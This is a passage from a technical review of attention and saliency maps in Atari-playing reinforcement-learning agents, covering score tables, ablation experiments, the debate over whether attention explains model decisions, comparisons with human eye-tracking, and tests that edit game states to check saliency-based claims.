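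But the researchers found these patterns by watching the maps and the play together. The same bullet could brighten the spot and trigger the move even if the agent doesn't use the spot as a threshold. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* lists six claims from their paper, including the tripwires and path scanning, and marks none of them as tested by an experiment. To test the tripwires, one could paste in bullets at different distances from the ship and check whether the agent starts to move at the distance the map predicts.

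Mott and colleagues did cross-check path scanning, using the blur-based saliency maps of Greydanus and colleagues. In a Ms. Pacman frame, blurring affected the policy mostly right around Pacman. The areas where blurring affected the value estimate matched the attention map that ran further ahead along the corridors. This is evidence that the agent uses the distant paths to predict reward, but not that it plans a route by scanning them.

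### A fish pasted into Seaquest

The most direct experiment in the paper tests whether the agent reacts to objects or merely repeats familiar patterns. Mott and colleagues pasted a fish into the frames of Seaquest at the start of an episode, coming from the left, which never happens in training. They changed only the pixels, so the fish did not exist in the game itself and no shot could destroy it.

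The agent attended to the fish, moved towards it, fired and turned away. When the fish was still there, the agent turned back and fired again. One reviewer called this test "extremely convincing" in the reviews published by NeurIPS (2019), the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper.

It is convincing evidence that the agent was not just replaying button presses in that episode, but weaker evidence about the attention map. Because of the bottleneck, information about the fish must have reached the action through some of the weighted cells, but not necessarily through the bright cells over the fish. Setting the weights of those bright cells to zero while leaving the fish on the screen would show whether the agent still fires.

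### Scores

The attention agent had higher median and mean scores than two agents without attention, although the bottleneck could easily have made it worse. Mott and colleagues gave both comparison agents a deeper vision network. One has an LSTM and the other, the "feedforward" agent, has no memory. The scores are human-normalised, so random play is 0% and a reference human is 100%. Over all the games, the attention agent had a median of 407.1%, against 284.5% for the feedforward agent and 45.0% for the LSTM agent. The means, in the same order, were 1,649.0%, 1,479.5% and 1,222.0%.

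Individual games differed enormously:

| Game | Feedforward | LSTM | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 118% | 2% | 118% |
| Breakout | 2,964% | 2,917% | 2,284% |
| Space Invaders | 3,230% | 3,413% | 3,668% |
| Ms. Pacman | 196% | 6% | 443% |
| Amidar | 51% | 3% | 1,139% |
| James Bond | 846% | 5,819% | 320% |
| Kangaroo | 179% | 174% | 1% |
| Battle Zone | 152% | 216% | 2% |
| Chopper Command | 5,885% | 8,622% | 12% |

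The bottleneck therefore didn't lower performance on average, but in a few games the attention agent barely learned to play. One of these was Battle Zone, which is surprising because it was among the six games the researchers used to choose their training settings. The LSTM agent's score of 2% in Pong is just as surprising, and suggests that this agent is a weak baseline. A single attention agent trained on all the games at once did much worse than the agents trained on a single game in almost all of them, and also scored 2% in Pong.

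In a review published by NeurIPS, one reviewer asked why attention should ever hurt, since the agent could always spread its weights evenly. Mott and colleagues explained in their published reply that even weights average the whole screen together, so the agent loses local information. They also suspected, but did not test, that attention causes a problem with assigning credit during training, because the agent has to be attending to the right place before a reward can strengthen the right connection.

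Another reviewer asked whether the attention maps showed why the agent failed in games like Chopper Command. Explaining such failures would have been a good use of the maps, but the reply did not include an answer.

### Removing the top-down queries

Mott and colleagues trained two altered agents on seven games to test whether the queries need to come from memory. One agent learned queries that stayed the same whatever happened in the game. The other had no queries and weighted each cell by the size of its key.

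| Game | Fixed queries | No queries | Queries from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar | 225.7% | 547.5% | 903.6% |
| Asteroids | 88.0% | 126.4% | 541.1% |
| Berzerk | 285.3% | 334.1% | 1,153.9% |
| Enduro | 274.8% | 274.5% | 274.7% |
| Ms. Pacman | 198.4% | 199.6% | 414.3% |
| Seaquest | 1,435.9% | 49.4% | 28.2% |
| Space Invaders | 1,798.1% | 2,395.2% | 3,512.8% |

The paper reports that removing top-down queries significantly reduced performance in six of the seven games, but its final scores show drops in only five. Enduro was a tie, and in Seaquest the agent with fixed queries scored about 50 times as high as the original design. Mott and colleagues suggest that the enemies in Seaquest follow such a regular pattern that the agent has little need for sequential decisions, but this does not explain why the agent with no queries also did badly.

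In Seaquest, the agent with queries from memory scores 28.2% in this comparison but 546.5% in the paper's main results. If scores for the same design can differ by a factor of 19, a comparison in any single game proves little. The five drops together are still decent evidence that queries from memory help.

A reviewer pointed out that removing these queries both cuts off the agent's access to its overall picture of the game and stops its queries from changing over time. Mott and colleagues replied that the altered agents can still change their attention over time, because the ConvLSTM carries information forward from earlier frames. This is a reasonable defence of the experiment, but it makes the attention maps harder to interpret.

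### Does the map show what the agent uses?

A softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so the agent could collect useful information from hundreds of cells that look dark on the map. In the case above, where one cell has a logit of 4 and the other 539 have 0, the dark cells together hold 91% of the weight.

Mott and colleagues tested this by setting every weight below a tenth of the map's maximum to zero and rescaling the rest to sum to 1. In the four-cell example, this would remove B, C and D and leave A with all the weight. They ran the trained agents 15 times with the cut-off and 15 times without it:

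| Game | Score with the cut-off, relative to the normal agent |
|---|---|
| Breakout | 88% ± 11% |
| Ms. Pacman | 89% ± 13% |
| Seaquest | 116% ± 29% |
| Space Invaders | 98% ± 12% |

They conclude that performance did not degrade. The margins are wide enough to allow a 20% loss in Breakout or Ms. Pacman, but the agents clearly did not depend on the dark cells for most of their score. This is a better validity test than most saliency maps have had, because it changes the agent's computation and measures how well it then plays.

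The test applies to cells, but a reader of the attention map wants to know about objects on the screen. The two convolutional layers give each cell a view of 20 by 20 pixels, although the cells are only 8 pixels apart. If the ConvLSTM applies its 3 by 3 filter to the current frame in the usual way, the view grows to 36 by 36 pixels, and a single pixel can affect as many as 25 cells. The agent could therefore get the position of a Pong ball from a nearby cell that looks like empty space on the map.

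The ConvLSTM also carries information forward in time, though only between neighbouring cells, as Mott and colleagues confirm in their reply to the reviewers. At one cell per decision and 15 decisions a second, information could cross the width of the screen in about 1.3 seconds. A bright cell may therefore matter because of what was next to it a moment ago.

Pham and Cangelosi (2025), in *Pay Attention to What and Where?*, found signs of this in the published videos of the agent. In Space Invaders, one map showed attention shifted to the top left of the aliens, and another showed it shifted to the bottom left. They attribute the shifts to the overlapping receptive fields of the convolutional layers. Several cells probably contain information about the same alien, and different queries select different cells. An error in enlarging the maps could not fully explain the shifts, because all four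 maps use the same grid and would shift in the same direction.

Pham and Cangelosi also could not make sense of the maps in some games the agent plays well, including Boxing and Crazy Climber, where it scored 744% and 644%. They judged the maps by eye and did not retrain the agent, for which they say no open-source code exists. They were promoting their own design, which uses views that do not overlap. Still, these examples show that an agent with a built-in map can score highly even when viewers cannot interpret the map.

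Even a perfectly placed attention map does not show how the agent uses the information, which later layers may discard. The LSTM also holds information from earlier steps, so the current answer may not affect the action. The cut-off test cannot detect this because it removes only the dark cells. Testing whether a bright cell matters would require removing it.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

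Language researchers had the same argument about networks that classify texts and give each word an attention weight. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that if these weights explained a prediction, they should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and changing them should change the prediction.

The experiments gave little support to either. On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and gradients was about 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Shuffling the weights among the words often barely changed the prediction. The researchers also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but left the prediction almost unchanged, and often found them. In one negative review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the alternatives emphasised "was", but the network assigned the same probability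 to the review being negative.

Jain and Wallace suspected that the layer before the attention mechanism lowered the correlation. This layer reads the text in both directions, so what it stores for one word may include information about all the others. When they replaced it with a simpler layer that processes each word separately, the correlation for film reviews rose to about 0.65. The ConvLSTM creates a similar problem in the Atari agent. The mixing is milder because information spreads only one cell at a time, but it continues throughout the game.

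Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that these alternative weights were artificial. Jain and Wallace had inserted them by hand, separately for each text, whereas a network computes its weights with parts trained together with the rest of it. Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that a fair challenge would need a complete network that produces the alternative weights itself. They trained such networks and found that they could match the original predictions with quite different weights, though not as different as Jain and Wallace's.

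Wiegreffe and Pinter then gave each set of weights to a simpler network that processes each word separately. On film reviews, it scored 0.905 out of 1 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the alternative ones. The original weights therefore contained real information about which words matter. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention can provide one explanation, though not the only one. Whether that is enough depends on whether the reader wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one.

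An attention map has to be faithful to support a stated strategy. *CAMAL* (2026), which trains vision models and reinforcement-learning agents to attend to marked objects, notes that attention to the right objects does not guarantee faithfulness. A Space Invaders map that highlights the ship and the nearest bullet is plausible because a person would look there too, but it may not be faithful.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also suggest checking first whether a network needs attention. On two sets of news texts, equal weights did almost as well as learned ones, so the learned weights could not explain much. The Atari agent probably does need learned weights, because equal weights would average away most of the location information. But Mott and colleagues do not report training an agent with equal weights, and their agent with fixed queries is only a rough substitute.

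A different attention map could have produced the same answer. According to *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019), weights cannot be recovered from the answer when there are more of them than independent value channels. This agent has 540 weights per map and at most 184 such channels. Because the weights must also sum to 1, there are at least 540 − 184 − 1 = 355 independent ways to shift weight between cells without changing the answer.

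*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) argues that this calculation ignores where the weights come from. In the Atari agent, the 72 numbers in a query determine all 540 weights, so most of the alternative maps could not come from any query. Wiegreffe and Pinter object similarly to weights inserted by hand. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes removing the ambiguity by converting the weights into a form that the output determines.

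The location code also makes sharp attention maps safer to read. If all the weight is on one cell, the answer contains that cell's location code, which no mixture of other cells can reproduce. This is because the waves in the code can be combined into a bump that reaches its maximum only at that cell, so moving any weight elsewhere would lower the weighted total. The same uniqueness isn't guaranteed for a map that spreads its weight widely. Mott and colleagues found both sharp and widely spread maps in Ms. Pacman and Space Invaders.

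*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that both sides of the original dispute relied mainly on experiments with text. An equivalent Atari experiment would train a second agent to choose the same actions as the first while making its attention maps as different as possible from the first agent's. If the second agent played equally well with very different maps, a tripwire beside the Space Invaders ship would describe one way of computing those actions, but there would be no reason, from the actions alone, to prefer it to another.

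## Other attention modules and the comparison with human gaze

The query-based agent passes all its visual input through four weighted sums. Other Atari agents with attention differ mainly in where the attention module is placed and whether it discards information. Both choices affect how much a bright or dark area on an attention map can reveal about the agent's strategy.

### Adding the cells together

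Sorokin, Seleznev and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Attention Recurrent Q-Network*, placed an attention module directly after the 7 by 7 grid of cells that a DQN's convolutional layers produce. In their version, each cell holds 256 numbers. The module gives cell $i$ a weight $g_i$, based on the cell's contents $v_i$ and the agent's memory of earlier frames, and adds the cells up:

$$z = \sum_{i=1}^{49} g_i v_i$$

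The weights sum to 1. The module reduces 12,544 numbers to the 256 in $z$, and only these reach the LSTM and the action forecasts. A "hard" version instead picks one cell at random, using the weights as probabilities, and ignores the other 48.

The soft version averaged 7,263 points in Seaquest, compared with 1,284 for a DQN, but only 11 in Breakout, where the DQN averaged 241. The published Breakout maps still show its attention following the ball, so an agent can produce a sensible-looking map while playing badly.

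One possible cause is the sum itself, which has no location code and so could lose the ball's position. Sorokin and colleagues suspected their training procedure, which showed the LSTM only four steps at a time. Using ten steps helped, but not enough to match the DQN. Later evidence makes the sum a less likely cause. In *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents*, Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues (2019) trained a version without memory, using PPO and a longer training run, that averaged 601 in Breakout.

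### Rescaling the cells instead

A module can also multiply each cell by a weight and keep the whole grid. *Learn to Interpret Atari Agents* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2019) adds such a module to Rainbow, an agent that combines several improvements to DQN. The "region-sensitive" module computes two weight maps, multiplies the grid by each, and adds the two results cell by cell, so the next layers still receive all 49 cells.

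Nikulin and colleagues' own module, Free-Lunch Saliency, computes one weight per cell with the function $\ln(1+e^x)$, so the weights are positive but need not sum to 1. Dividing them by their total lowered scores in five of six games.

This freedom makes the map less informative, because the next layer has separate weights for every cell and can undo the rescaling. Suppose two cells both contain the value 3, and the module multiplies one by 2 and the other by 0.5. If the next layer multiplies the first by 0.1 and the second by 0.4, each contributes 0.6 to the result, even though the first looks four times as bright on the map.

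Adding the cells together would prevent this, but when Nikulin and colleagues added a sum to their module, scores fell in all six games, for example from 6,634 to 3,356 in Beam Rider. The change also shrank the network from 1.84 million weights to 0.26 million, so the loss of position information may not be the only cause.

There was a similar trade-off with the sharpness of the attention maps. The "sparse" form of the module uses the standard convolutional layers, so each cell covers a large area and the maps are coarse. The "dense" form uses smaller, more closely spaced views and produces crisp maps, but it fits into memory only with the sum, and it scored below the agent without attention in five of six games.

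Yang and colleagues dealt with coarse cells by showing only the highest-scoring cell on each map, marking every pixel that could have affected its score. They call the marked area a "gaze". It covers roughly 36 by 36 pixels, or 18% of the frame, which is too large to single out one object in a crowded scene.

In Enduro, one gaze followed the player's car and the other usually watched the traffic ahead. When the agent had 13 cars left to pass that day, the second gaze moved to the counter at the bottom of the screen. The researchers describe the agent as counting down and celebrating early. A simpler explanation is that the counter helps predict future reward, because rewards stop when it reaches zero. The agent kept driving without collisions, which suggests the second gaze had little to do with steering.

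### Separate maps for the action and the forecast

Itaya, Hirakawa and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Explanation using Attention Mechanism in Actor-Critic-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, addressed this ambiguity by giving an A3C agent two attention modules. After a shared set of layers, the network splits into one branch for the policy and one for the value estimate. Each branch multiplies its own grid by its own mask of weights between 0 and 1.

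The masks differed in plausible ways. In Space Invaders, the value mask covered all the remaining aliens and shrank as their number fell. In Seaquest, the policy mask highlighted the oxygen gauge when it was low and the agent was about to surface, but not after the gauge had refilled.

To test whether the policy mask mattered, the researchers replaced each weight $M$ with $1-M$ while the agent played. Mean scores fell by more than 92% in all six games. In Breakout, the mean fell from 640 to 1.8, close to the 1.2 of random play. But inversion also gives the next layers combinations of values that did not occur in training, so scores might fall this far even if the mask were a poor guide to what the network uses. Dimming only the dark cells, or the same number of randomly chosen cells, would distinguish between these two explanations.

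In a second, more informative experiment, the researchers pasted a full oxygen gauge onto the screen while the Seaquest agent was rising to refill its oxygen. The submarine rose for two more frames of the published sequence and then descended. This supports a usable rule, "it surfaces when the gauge is low", although one sequence cannot show how reliably the agent follows it.

### Attention to stored situations

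In *Towards Better Interpretability in Deep Q-Networks* (Annasamy and Sycara, 2018), the attention is over 20 learned "keys" for each action, rather than over the screen. The network summarises the whole screen in 256 numbers and compares this summary with each key. Every key has a fixed value between −25 and 25, and the forecast for an action is the average of these values, weighted by how well the keys match the summary. If 80% of the weight for "up" falls on a key with value 10 and 20% on a key with value −5, the forecast is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7.

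The attention map charts actions against possible returns. To find out what a key represents, the researchers trained another part of the network to redraw each screen from its summary, then used it to draw the keys. The keys stay the same from frame to frame, so drawing them is an attempt to explain the whole policy.

In Ms. Pacman, the drawings showed yellow blobs in many places. Annasamy and Sycara suspected that the agent had memorised positions of Pacman and the action to take in each. To test how well the drawings captured the policy, they chose actions according to which drawings most resembled the current screen. These choices matched the agent's at most 31% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing among nine actions, so the drawings contain some information about the policy but describe it poorly.

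Changing the game gave clearer evidence of memorisation. The agent ignored an extra pellet placed right beside a route it had learned. In Space Invaders, it usually cleared a triangular group of aliens by shooting from the left, and it kept shooting from the left, without success, when the researchers turned the triangle upside down.

### What the modules cost in score

The table shows average scores without and with each module. Training differed so much between papers that only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

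| Design | Where the module sits | What passes through | Breakout | Seaquest | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorokin and colleagues, soft | Between the convolutional layers and the LSTM | One sum of all cells | 72 → 11 | 1,421 → 7,263 | 571 → 650 |
| Yang and colleagues | After the convolutional layers | Every cell, rescaled | 371 → 434 | 73,601 → 245,307 | 3,001 → 19,670 |
| Nikulin and colleagues, sparse | After the convolutional layers | Every cell, rescaled | 618 → 624 | 1,920 → 2,440 | 3,867 → 9,359 |
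| Nikulin and colleagues, dense | After finer convolutional layers | One sum of rescaled cells | 618 → 532 | 1,920 → 1,368 | 3,867 → 1,549 |
| Itaya and colleagues | In the policy and value branches | Every cell, rescaled | 662 → 640 | 2,728 → 6,702 | 18,532 → 19,213 |
| Annasamy and Sycara | After the summary of the screen | A mixture of fixed values | – | – | 563 → 979 |

Modules that only rescale the cells lower scores little or not at all in these games, but the large gains reported for them are doubtful. Yang and colleagues report an improvement in Space Invaders over their own re-run of Rainbow, which scored 3,001, but the original Rainbow scored 18,789. When Nikulin and colleagues trained the region-sensitive module with PPO, it scored below the agent without attention in Space Invaders. Their own sparse module averaged 9,359, with a standard deviation of 13,230. Itaya and colleagues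 report the best of five training runs for each design. Annasamy and Sycara also changed how their agent explores, so attention may not explain their gains.

### Putting the map back on the objects

All the maps of the screen described so far come from convolutional layers whose cells receive information from overlapping areas. This overlap causes the displacement that Pham and Cangelosi found in the query-based agent's maps. The displacement can be large. In the standard DQN, stretching the 7 by 7 grid over an 84-pixel screen gives each cell a square 12 pixels wide, but each cell receives information from an area 36 pixels wide, and neighbouring areas start only 8 pixels apart.

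The leftmost cell sees pixels 0 to 36, which are centred on 18, but the map draws it over pixels 0 to 12, centred on 6. The rightmost cell's view is centred on 66, while its square on the map is centred on 78. An object near the edge can thus appear 12 pixels too far out, or 14% of the screen's width. More generally, if the views are $L$ pixels wide and start $S$ pixels apart on a screen of width $W$, the view of cell $m$ starts at $mS$, but the stretched map draws it starting at

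$$mS \cdot \frac{W}{W + S - L}$$

The two agree for every cell only if $S = L$, meaning that the views do not overlap. As in the query-based agent, overlap also lets the network get information about the same object from many cells.

Pham and Cangelosi's Interpretable Feature Extractor starts with two layers that process the screen in non-overlapping blocks. The first uses blocks of 3 by 3 pixels, and the second combines these into blocks of 6 by 6, which form a grid of 14 by 14 cells. A small network scores each cell, a softmax turns the scores into weights, and the agent multiplies each cell by its weight. The layers that follow use overlapping blocks, as is usual, because they learn more efficiently.

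The agent receives four frames at once, so a moving ball leaves a short trail on the map. In Pong and Enduro, the trails followed the objects closely, but a version with overlapping views in the first layers produced blurred, shifted maps.

The clearer maps did not noticeably reduce scores. The researchers trained on 57 games for 50 million frames each. The median and mean columns in their results appear to be swapped, since a few very high scores usually pull the Atari mean far above the median. If so, the median human-normalised score was 157% with the new design, 146% with attention over overlapping views, and 140% without attention. The means were 944%, 955% and 922%. Leaving out the ordinary layers after the mask reduced the median to 134%, which supports including them.

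This settles where to draw the weights, but not whether they explain the action. The researchers judged the maps by eye and did not test them by removing bright or dark cells. They report clear maps in all 57 games regardless of the agent's score, which helps readability but means that a clear map reveals little about the quality of the strategy. They also had to repeat training in games such as Tennis, where an agent that learned to do nothing produced blurred maps.

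An agent trained only on the game Krull still produced a readable map when the researchers showed it Hero, and an agent trained only on Hero did the same for Krull. They take this as a sign that some knowledge transfers between games. But an agent that has never played Hero has no learned strategy for it, so its map may be highlighting things that stand out visually in any game.

### Removing the background before training

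Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, decide what the agent may see before it starts learning. An object detector draws a box around each object, and everything outside the boxes turns black. The researchers compared four versions of this object-centric masking:

- Object masks keep the original pixels inside the boxes.
- Binary masks fill every box with white, which removes colour and shape.
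- Class masks give each type of object its own shade.
- Planes put each type of object in a separate image.

The PPO agents were trained on 12 games for 40 million frames each, with three runs per game. All versions reached a perfect 21 in Pong. In Ms. Pacman, agents with masks scored between 4,549 and 7,188, compared with 3,174 for agents that saw the ordinary grey screen, even though the masks removed the walls of the maze.

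Every agent gets the same mask, so unlike a learned attention map, it does not show what a particular agent relies on. It does rule out some explanations of an agent's behaviour. An agent with binary masks cannot be responding to the colour of a ghost, or to the digits of a score display that the detector leaves out. For ordinary agents, a dark area on a saliency map can only suggest that the agent is not responding to what is there.

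The guarantee covers only what the agent sees on the screen. In River Raid, the player flies along a river. The masks hide its banks, yet the masked agents scored about 8,000, the same as agents that saw everything. When the researchers straightened the river, the masked agents' scores fell to between 2,705 and 2,932, while the agents that saw everything scored 6,689. The masked agents had apparently memorised the river's course. Masking did make agents less sensitive to changed colours, and it weakened the Pong agents' reliance on the opponent's paddle. However, changes to how objects move still caused large drops in some games.

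The choice of objects also builds a human judgement into the agent. If the detector misses something important, the agent cannot use it.

### Recording where people look

Some researchers compare agents' maps with where people look while playing. *Atari-HEAD* (Zhang, Walshe and colleagues, 2019) presents 117 hours of eye-tracking recordings from four amateur players across 20 games, including Breakout and Space Invaders but not Pong. The tracker measured gaze 1,000 times a second, with an average error of less than 1% of the screen.

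People take 250 to 300 milliseconds to react, so at the console's normal speed, the recorded action is a response to an earlier screen. In one Breakout example, the player responded 17 frames late and missed the ball. Zhang and colleagues therefore paused the game at every frame until the player pressed a key. Players could hold a key down to run the game at 20 frames a second.

This made the recordings more accurate and the players much better. They averaged 440 points in Breakout, compared with 32 in an earlier study of people playing at full speed. It also means the recordings show how people look at a game when they have time to think. On one difficult frame of Frostbite, a player spent more than a second and made several eye movements.

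To compare gaze with a saliency map, researchers first blur the recorded gaze points into a smooth map. One common measure is the correlation coefficient (CC), which is 1 for maps with the same pattern and 0 for unrelated ones. Another is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If $Q$ is the human map and $P$ is the agent's, both scaled to sum to 1, it is essentially

$$KL = \sum_i Q_i \log \frac{Q_i}{P_i}$$

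where the sum runs over all pixels and lower values mean a closer match. Pixels that the person ignored have $Q_i = 0$ and add nothing, so the measure mainly penalises an agent for missing what the person looked at.

The choice of measure can reverse a comparison, as an invented Breakout frame with only four regions shows:

| | Ball | Paddle | Bricks | Lives | CC | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
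| Person | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | | |
| Agent A | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.69 |
| Agent B | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.78 | 1.19 |

Agent B has the higher correlation because it shares the person's main focus. Agent A has the better divergence score because it covers both things the person looked at, although it also responds to the bricks and lives.

A third measure, normalised scanpath saliency (NSS), rescales the agent's map to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then averages the rescaled values at the points where the person looked. A score of 0 is chance level.

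### Agents' maps during training

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, used these recordings to compare human gaze with the attention of PPO agents throughout training on six games, including Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Seaquest. They made the agents' saliency maps with the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues. Because agents reach different situations from expert players, the researchers trained a network to predict where a person would look in any frame. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.56 with gaze data held out from training.

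On frames from the trained agents' games, the average correlation between the agents' maps and the predicted human maps rose from 0.170 before training to 0.320 afterwards. The starting value is above zero because even an untrained network responds to conspicuous objects. The final correlation is modest, since a linear relation with the predicted human map accounts for only about 10% of the variation in the agents' maps (0.320² ≈ 0.10).

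Within each game, similarity to human gaze correlated with the agent's score, at 0.81 on average. Both usually increase with training, which is enough to make them correlate, so this is weaker evidence than it looks. A comparison of trained agents from several other algorithms, which partly avoids this problem, gave an average correlation of 0.63 over five games.

Nikulin and colleagues compared agents with different attention modules, measuring their maps against an earlier, smaller release of the gaze recordings, and found no clear winner. In Breakout, the sparse module had the highest game score of the five designs but the lowest NSS, at 0.51. The dense module had the highest NSS, at 1.39. They write that all the models did better than random, but the dense module's NSS was below zero in both Ms. Pacman and Space Invaders.

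Guo and colleagues also varied the discount factor. The agents' maps were most similar to human gaze at 0.9, where a reward 20 decisions away counts for 12% of its value. In Breakout, these agents responded mainly to the ball. Agents with a discount factor of 0.9999 responded mainly to the number of lives left, which people rarely look at, presumably because they already know how many they have.

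### Looking alike and deciding alike

Similar maps do not imply similar reasoning, and the clearest evidence comes from the frames just before an agent lost a life. In Ms. Pacman and Seaquest, the agents' maps resembled human gaze more closely in these frames than in ordinary play. In one example, both the agent's map and the human map highlighted Pacman and a nearby ghost, but the agent then ran into the ghost. In a Breakout frame, both maps highlighted a ball that could still be saved, but the agent missed it. Guo and colleagues describe such cases as right attention with a wrong decision.

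A person and an agent may focus on the same object simply because the game makes it important. A good Breakout player has to respond to the ball, whether by predicting its path, keeping the paddle underneath it or recalling a memorised move for each position. Guo and colleagues trained on a version of the games without random actions, where memorised moves can work well.

The two kinds of map also measure different things. An eye tracker records where the eyes point, but not what people notice beside that point or remember from a moment ago. A blur map records the network's sensitivity, and the agent never has to choose where to look. The maps can therefore differ even if the agent's strategy is no worse than a person's, or match even if its strategy is not human.

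An attention map's resemblance to human gaze is even weaker evidence when researchers have trained the agent for it. Zhang and colleagues found that adding predicted human gaze to an agent that imitates human players improved its game performance by 115%, which shows that gaze contains useful information about the task. But if an agent receives human gaze as part of its input, a map that resembles human gaze mostly reflects what the designers supplied.

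Guo and colleagues recommend using the comparison to find frames worth investigating. In Montezuma's Revenge, for example, the agents' maps were less similar to human gaze just before the agents lost a life, and in one frame the agent's map was dark over an enemy that the human map highlighted. This suggests the agent died because it did not respond to the enemy. Moving or removing the enemy in the same frame would show whether the enemy affects the agent's action.

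## Testing a saliency-based explanation by changing the game

Researchers often use saliency maps to explain what an agent does with a highlighted part of the screen, such as aiming at a tunnel or tracking an alien. They can test such an explanation by changing the game and watching how the agent responds, but few have done so.

### 46 claims and three tests

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen reviewed 90 papers that cited a saliency method for game-playing agents. Eleven used saliency maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour, making 46 claims in total. Every claim took the bright areas to be what the agent was focusing on. Forty also offered an explanation of the behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence.

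Two of the three examples come from Annasamy and Sycara, who added a pellet to Ms. Pacman and turned a triangle of aliens upside down in Space Invaders. The third comes from Rupprecht and colleagues, who concluded from computer-generated Seaquest screens that their agent had not learned when to surface for oxygen. They then ran several games and found that the agent died mostly from suffocation, not collisions. This confirms that the agent surfaces too late but does not explain why.

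The sample is uneven, with 17 of the 46 claims coming from the paper by Yang and colleagues and eight from Greydanus and colleagues. The survey also counts claims rather than experiments, so it leaves out the test in which Greydanus and colleagues added hint pixels to their games. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) point out in *A Differentiable Atari VCS* that this test is the only case in which Greydanus and colleagues verified their maps.

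Some claims are worded so that no experiment could refute them. Zahavy and colleagues wrote that their Seaquest agent "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy, and Atrey and colleagues object that it is unclear what evidence would show that the agent had not misunderstood. The narrower claim that the agent treats divers as enemies would be easy to test. If it is true, the agent should fire just as often when someone replaces an enemy with a diver in the same position.

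### Writing a claim that can fail

Atrey and colleagues propose a standard form for claims based on saliency:

> {These objects} are salient ⟹ the agent has learned {this representation}, resulting in {this behaviour}.

For tunnelling in Breakout, the claim becomes that the salient bricks show that the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel, and that it therefore moves the paddle to send the ball there. Each part can be wrong separately. The bricks may be salient because the agent has learned something narrower than "tunnel", such as the appearance of one corner of the wall. Or the agent may recognise tunnels and use them to predict reward, but never aim at them.

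Testing the claim requires a change to the game, and the kind of change matters. Atrey and colleagues distinguish three:

| Kind of change | Pixels | Game state | The concept in the claim | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Changes | Same | Same | Blurring or adding noise |
| Semantics-preserving | Changes | Changes | Same | Mirroring the whole board |
| Fat-hand | Changes | Changes | Changes too | Moving the player somewhere else |

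Most saliency maps are made by distorting the screen image. Blurring the ball, for example, changes the picture but not the ball's position in the game. The game would never draw a blurred ball, and the network may respond strangely for that reason alone. If a researcher changes the game state instead, the game draws the new screen and continues under its own rules.

A fat-hand change alters more than the researcher intended. Suppose a researcher moves the player in a maze to test whether the agent avoids a ghost. The move also changes which pellets are nearby and which corridors are open, so if the agent acts differently, the ghost might not be the reason.

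*Toybox* (Tosch, Clary and colleagues, 2019) provides versions of Breakout, Amidar and Space Invaders that let a researcher pause a game, edit its state and resume play. These versions don't copy the Atari games exactly, but agents trained on them rank roughly as they do on the originals. Atrey and colleagues used the Breakout and Amidar versions to test three claims on agents trained with A2C.

### Moving the tunnel in Breakout

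If an agent has learned to identify tunnels, a tunnel should matter wherever it is. Atrey and colleagues took a frame in which the tunnel was salient and shifted the brick wall sideways. The tunnel became less salient when they moved the wall left and more salient when they moved it right.

The paddle was on the right, so the tunnel's distance from it could have explained this. An agent that aims at every tunnel might still depend more on one that is easy to reach. The researchers therefore moved the ball and paddle to the far left, and in another test mirrored the ball, paddle and bricks together. The pattern around the tunnel still differed from the original.

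This is good evidence that the agent has no general concept of a "tunnel", because the brightness depended on where the tunnel was. The agent could still have learned to use a tunnel in one familiar place. The result also provides little evidence about aiming, because the researchers measured saliency and not where the agent sent the ball. Their agent had no memory, unlike the one that Greydanus and colleagues had described as tunnelling, so the result does not directly refute the earlier interpretation of that agent.

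Tosch and colleagues measured where the ball went. For each brick in the wall, they removed the rest of its column, leaving a tunnel blocked only by that brick, and timed how long a PPO agent took to hit it. If the agent aimed at unfinished tunnels, it should have finished them quickly in many places, with some symmetry between left and right.

The agent finished one column near the centre very quickly, and the column to its left and some bricks in the upper left a little more slowly. All the others took about equally long. When the researchers watched the agent play, it kept hitting the ball to the same places whatever the wall looked like. So this agent does not look for the nearest unfinished tunnel. Its habits would still open a tunnel in an ordinary game, because it keeps hitting the same part of the wall.

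### Changing the score in Amidar

Amidar is a maze game like Pac-Man, in which the player covers passages while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player. Atrey and colleagues suggest that the agent might use the score as a clock. Because the game is deterministic, each score could correspond to a point on a memorised route, and the agent could choose its next move from the score.

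Researchers changed the displayed score in four ways and compared 1,000 steps of play with play in the original game, averaging over 50 runs. Every change altered the agent's reward, usually because the agent died early. Scores that jumped about were especially harmful. But the saliency of the score display changed over time in almost the same way as in the original game.

The table shows the correlation between how much the reward changed and how much the saliency changed for three kinds of saliency map. If saliency tracked the importance of the score, these correlations should be high.

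| Change to the displayed score | Object masking | Blur | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.27 | −0.10 | – |
| A random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.14 | −0.02 | 0.28 |
| One fixed number from 0 to 200 | 0.04 | −0.02 | 0.29 |
| Starts at 3,000 and falls by 1 to 20 per step | 0.12 | −0.09 | 0.26 |

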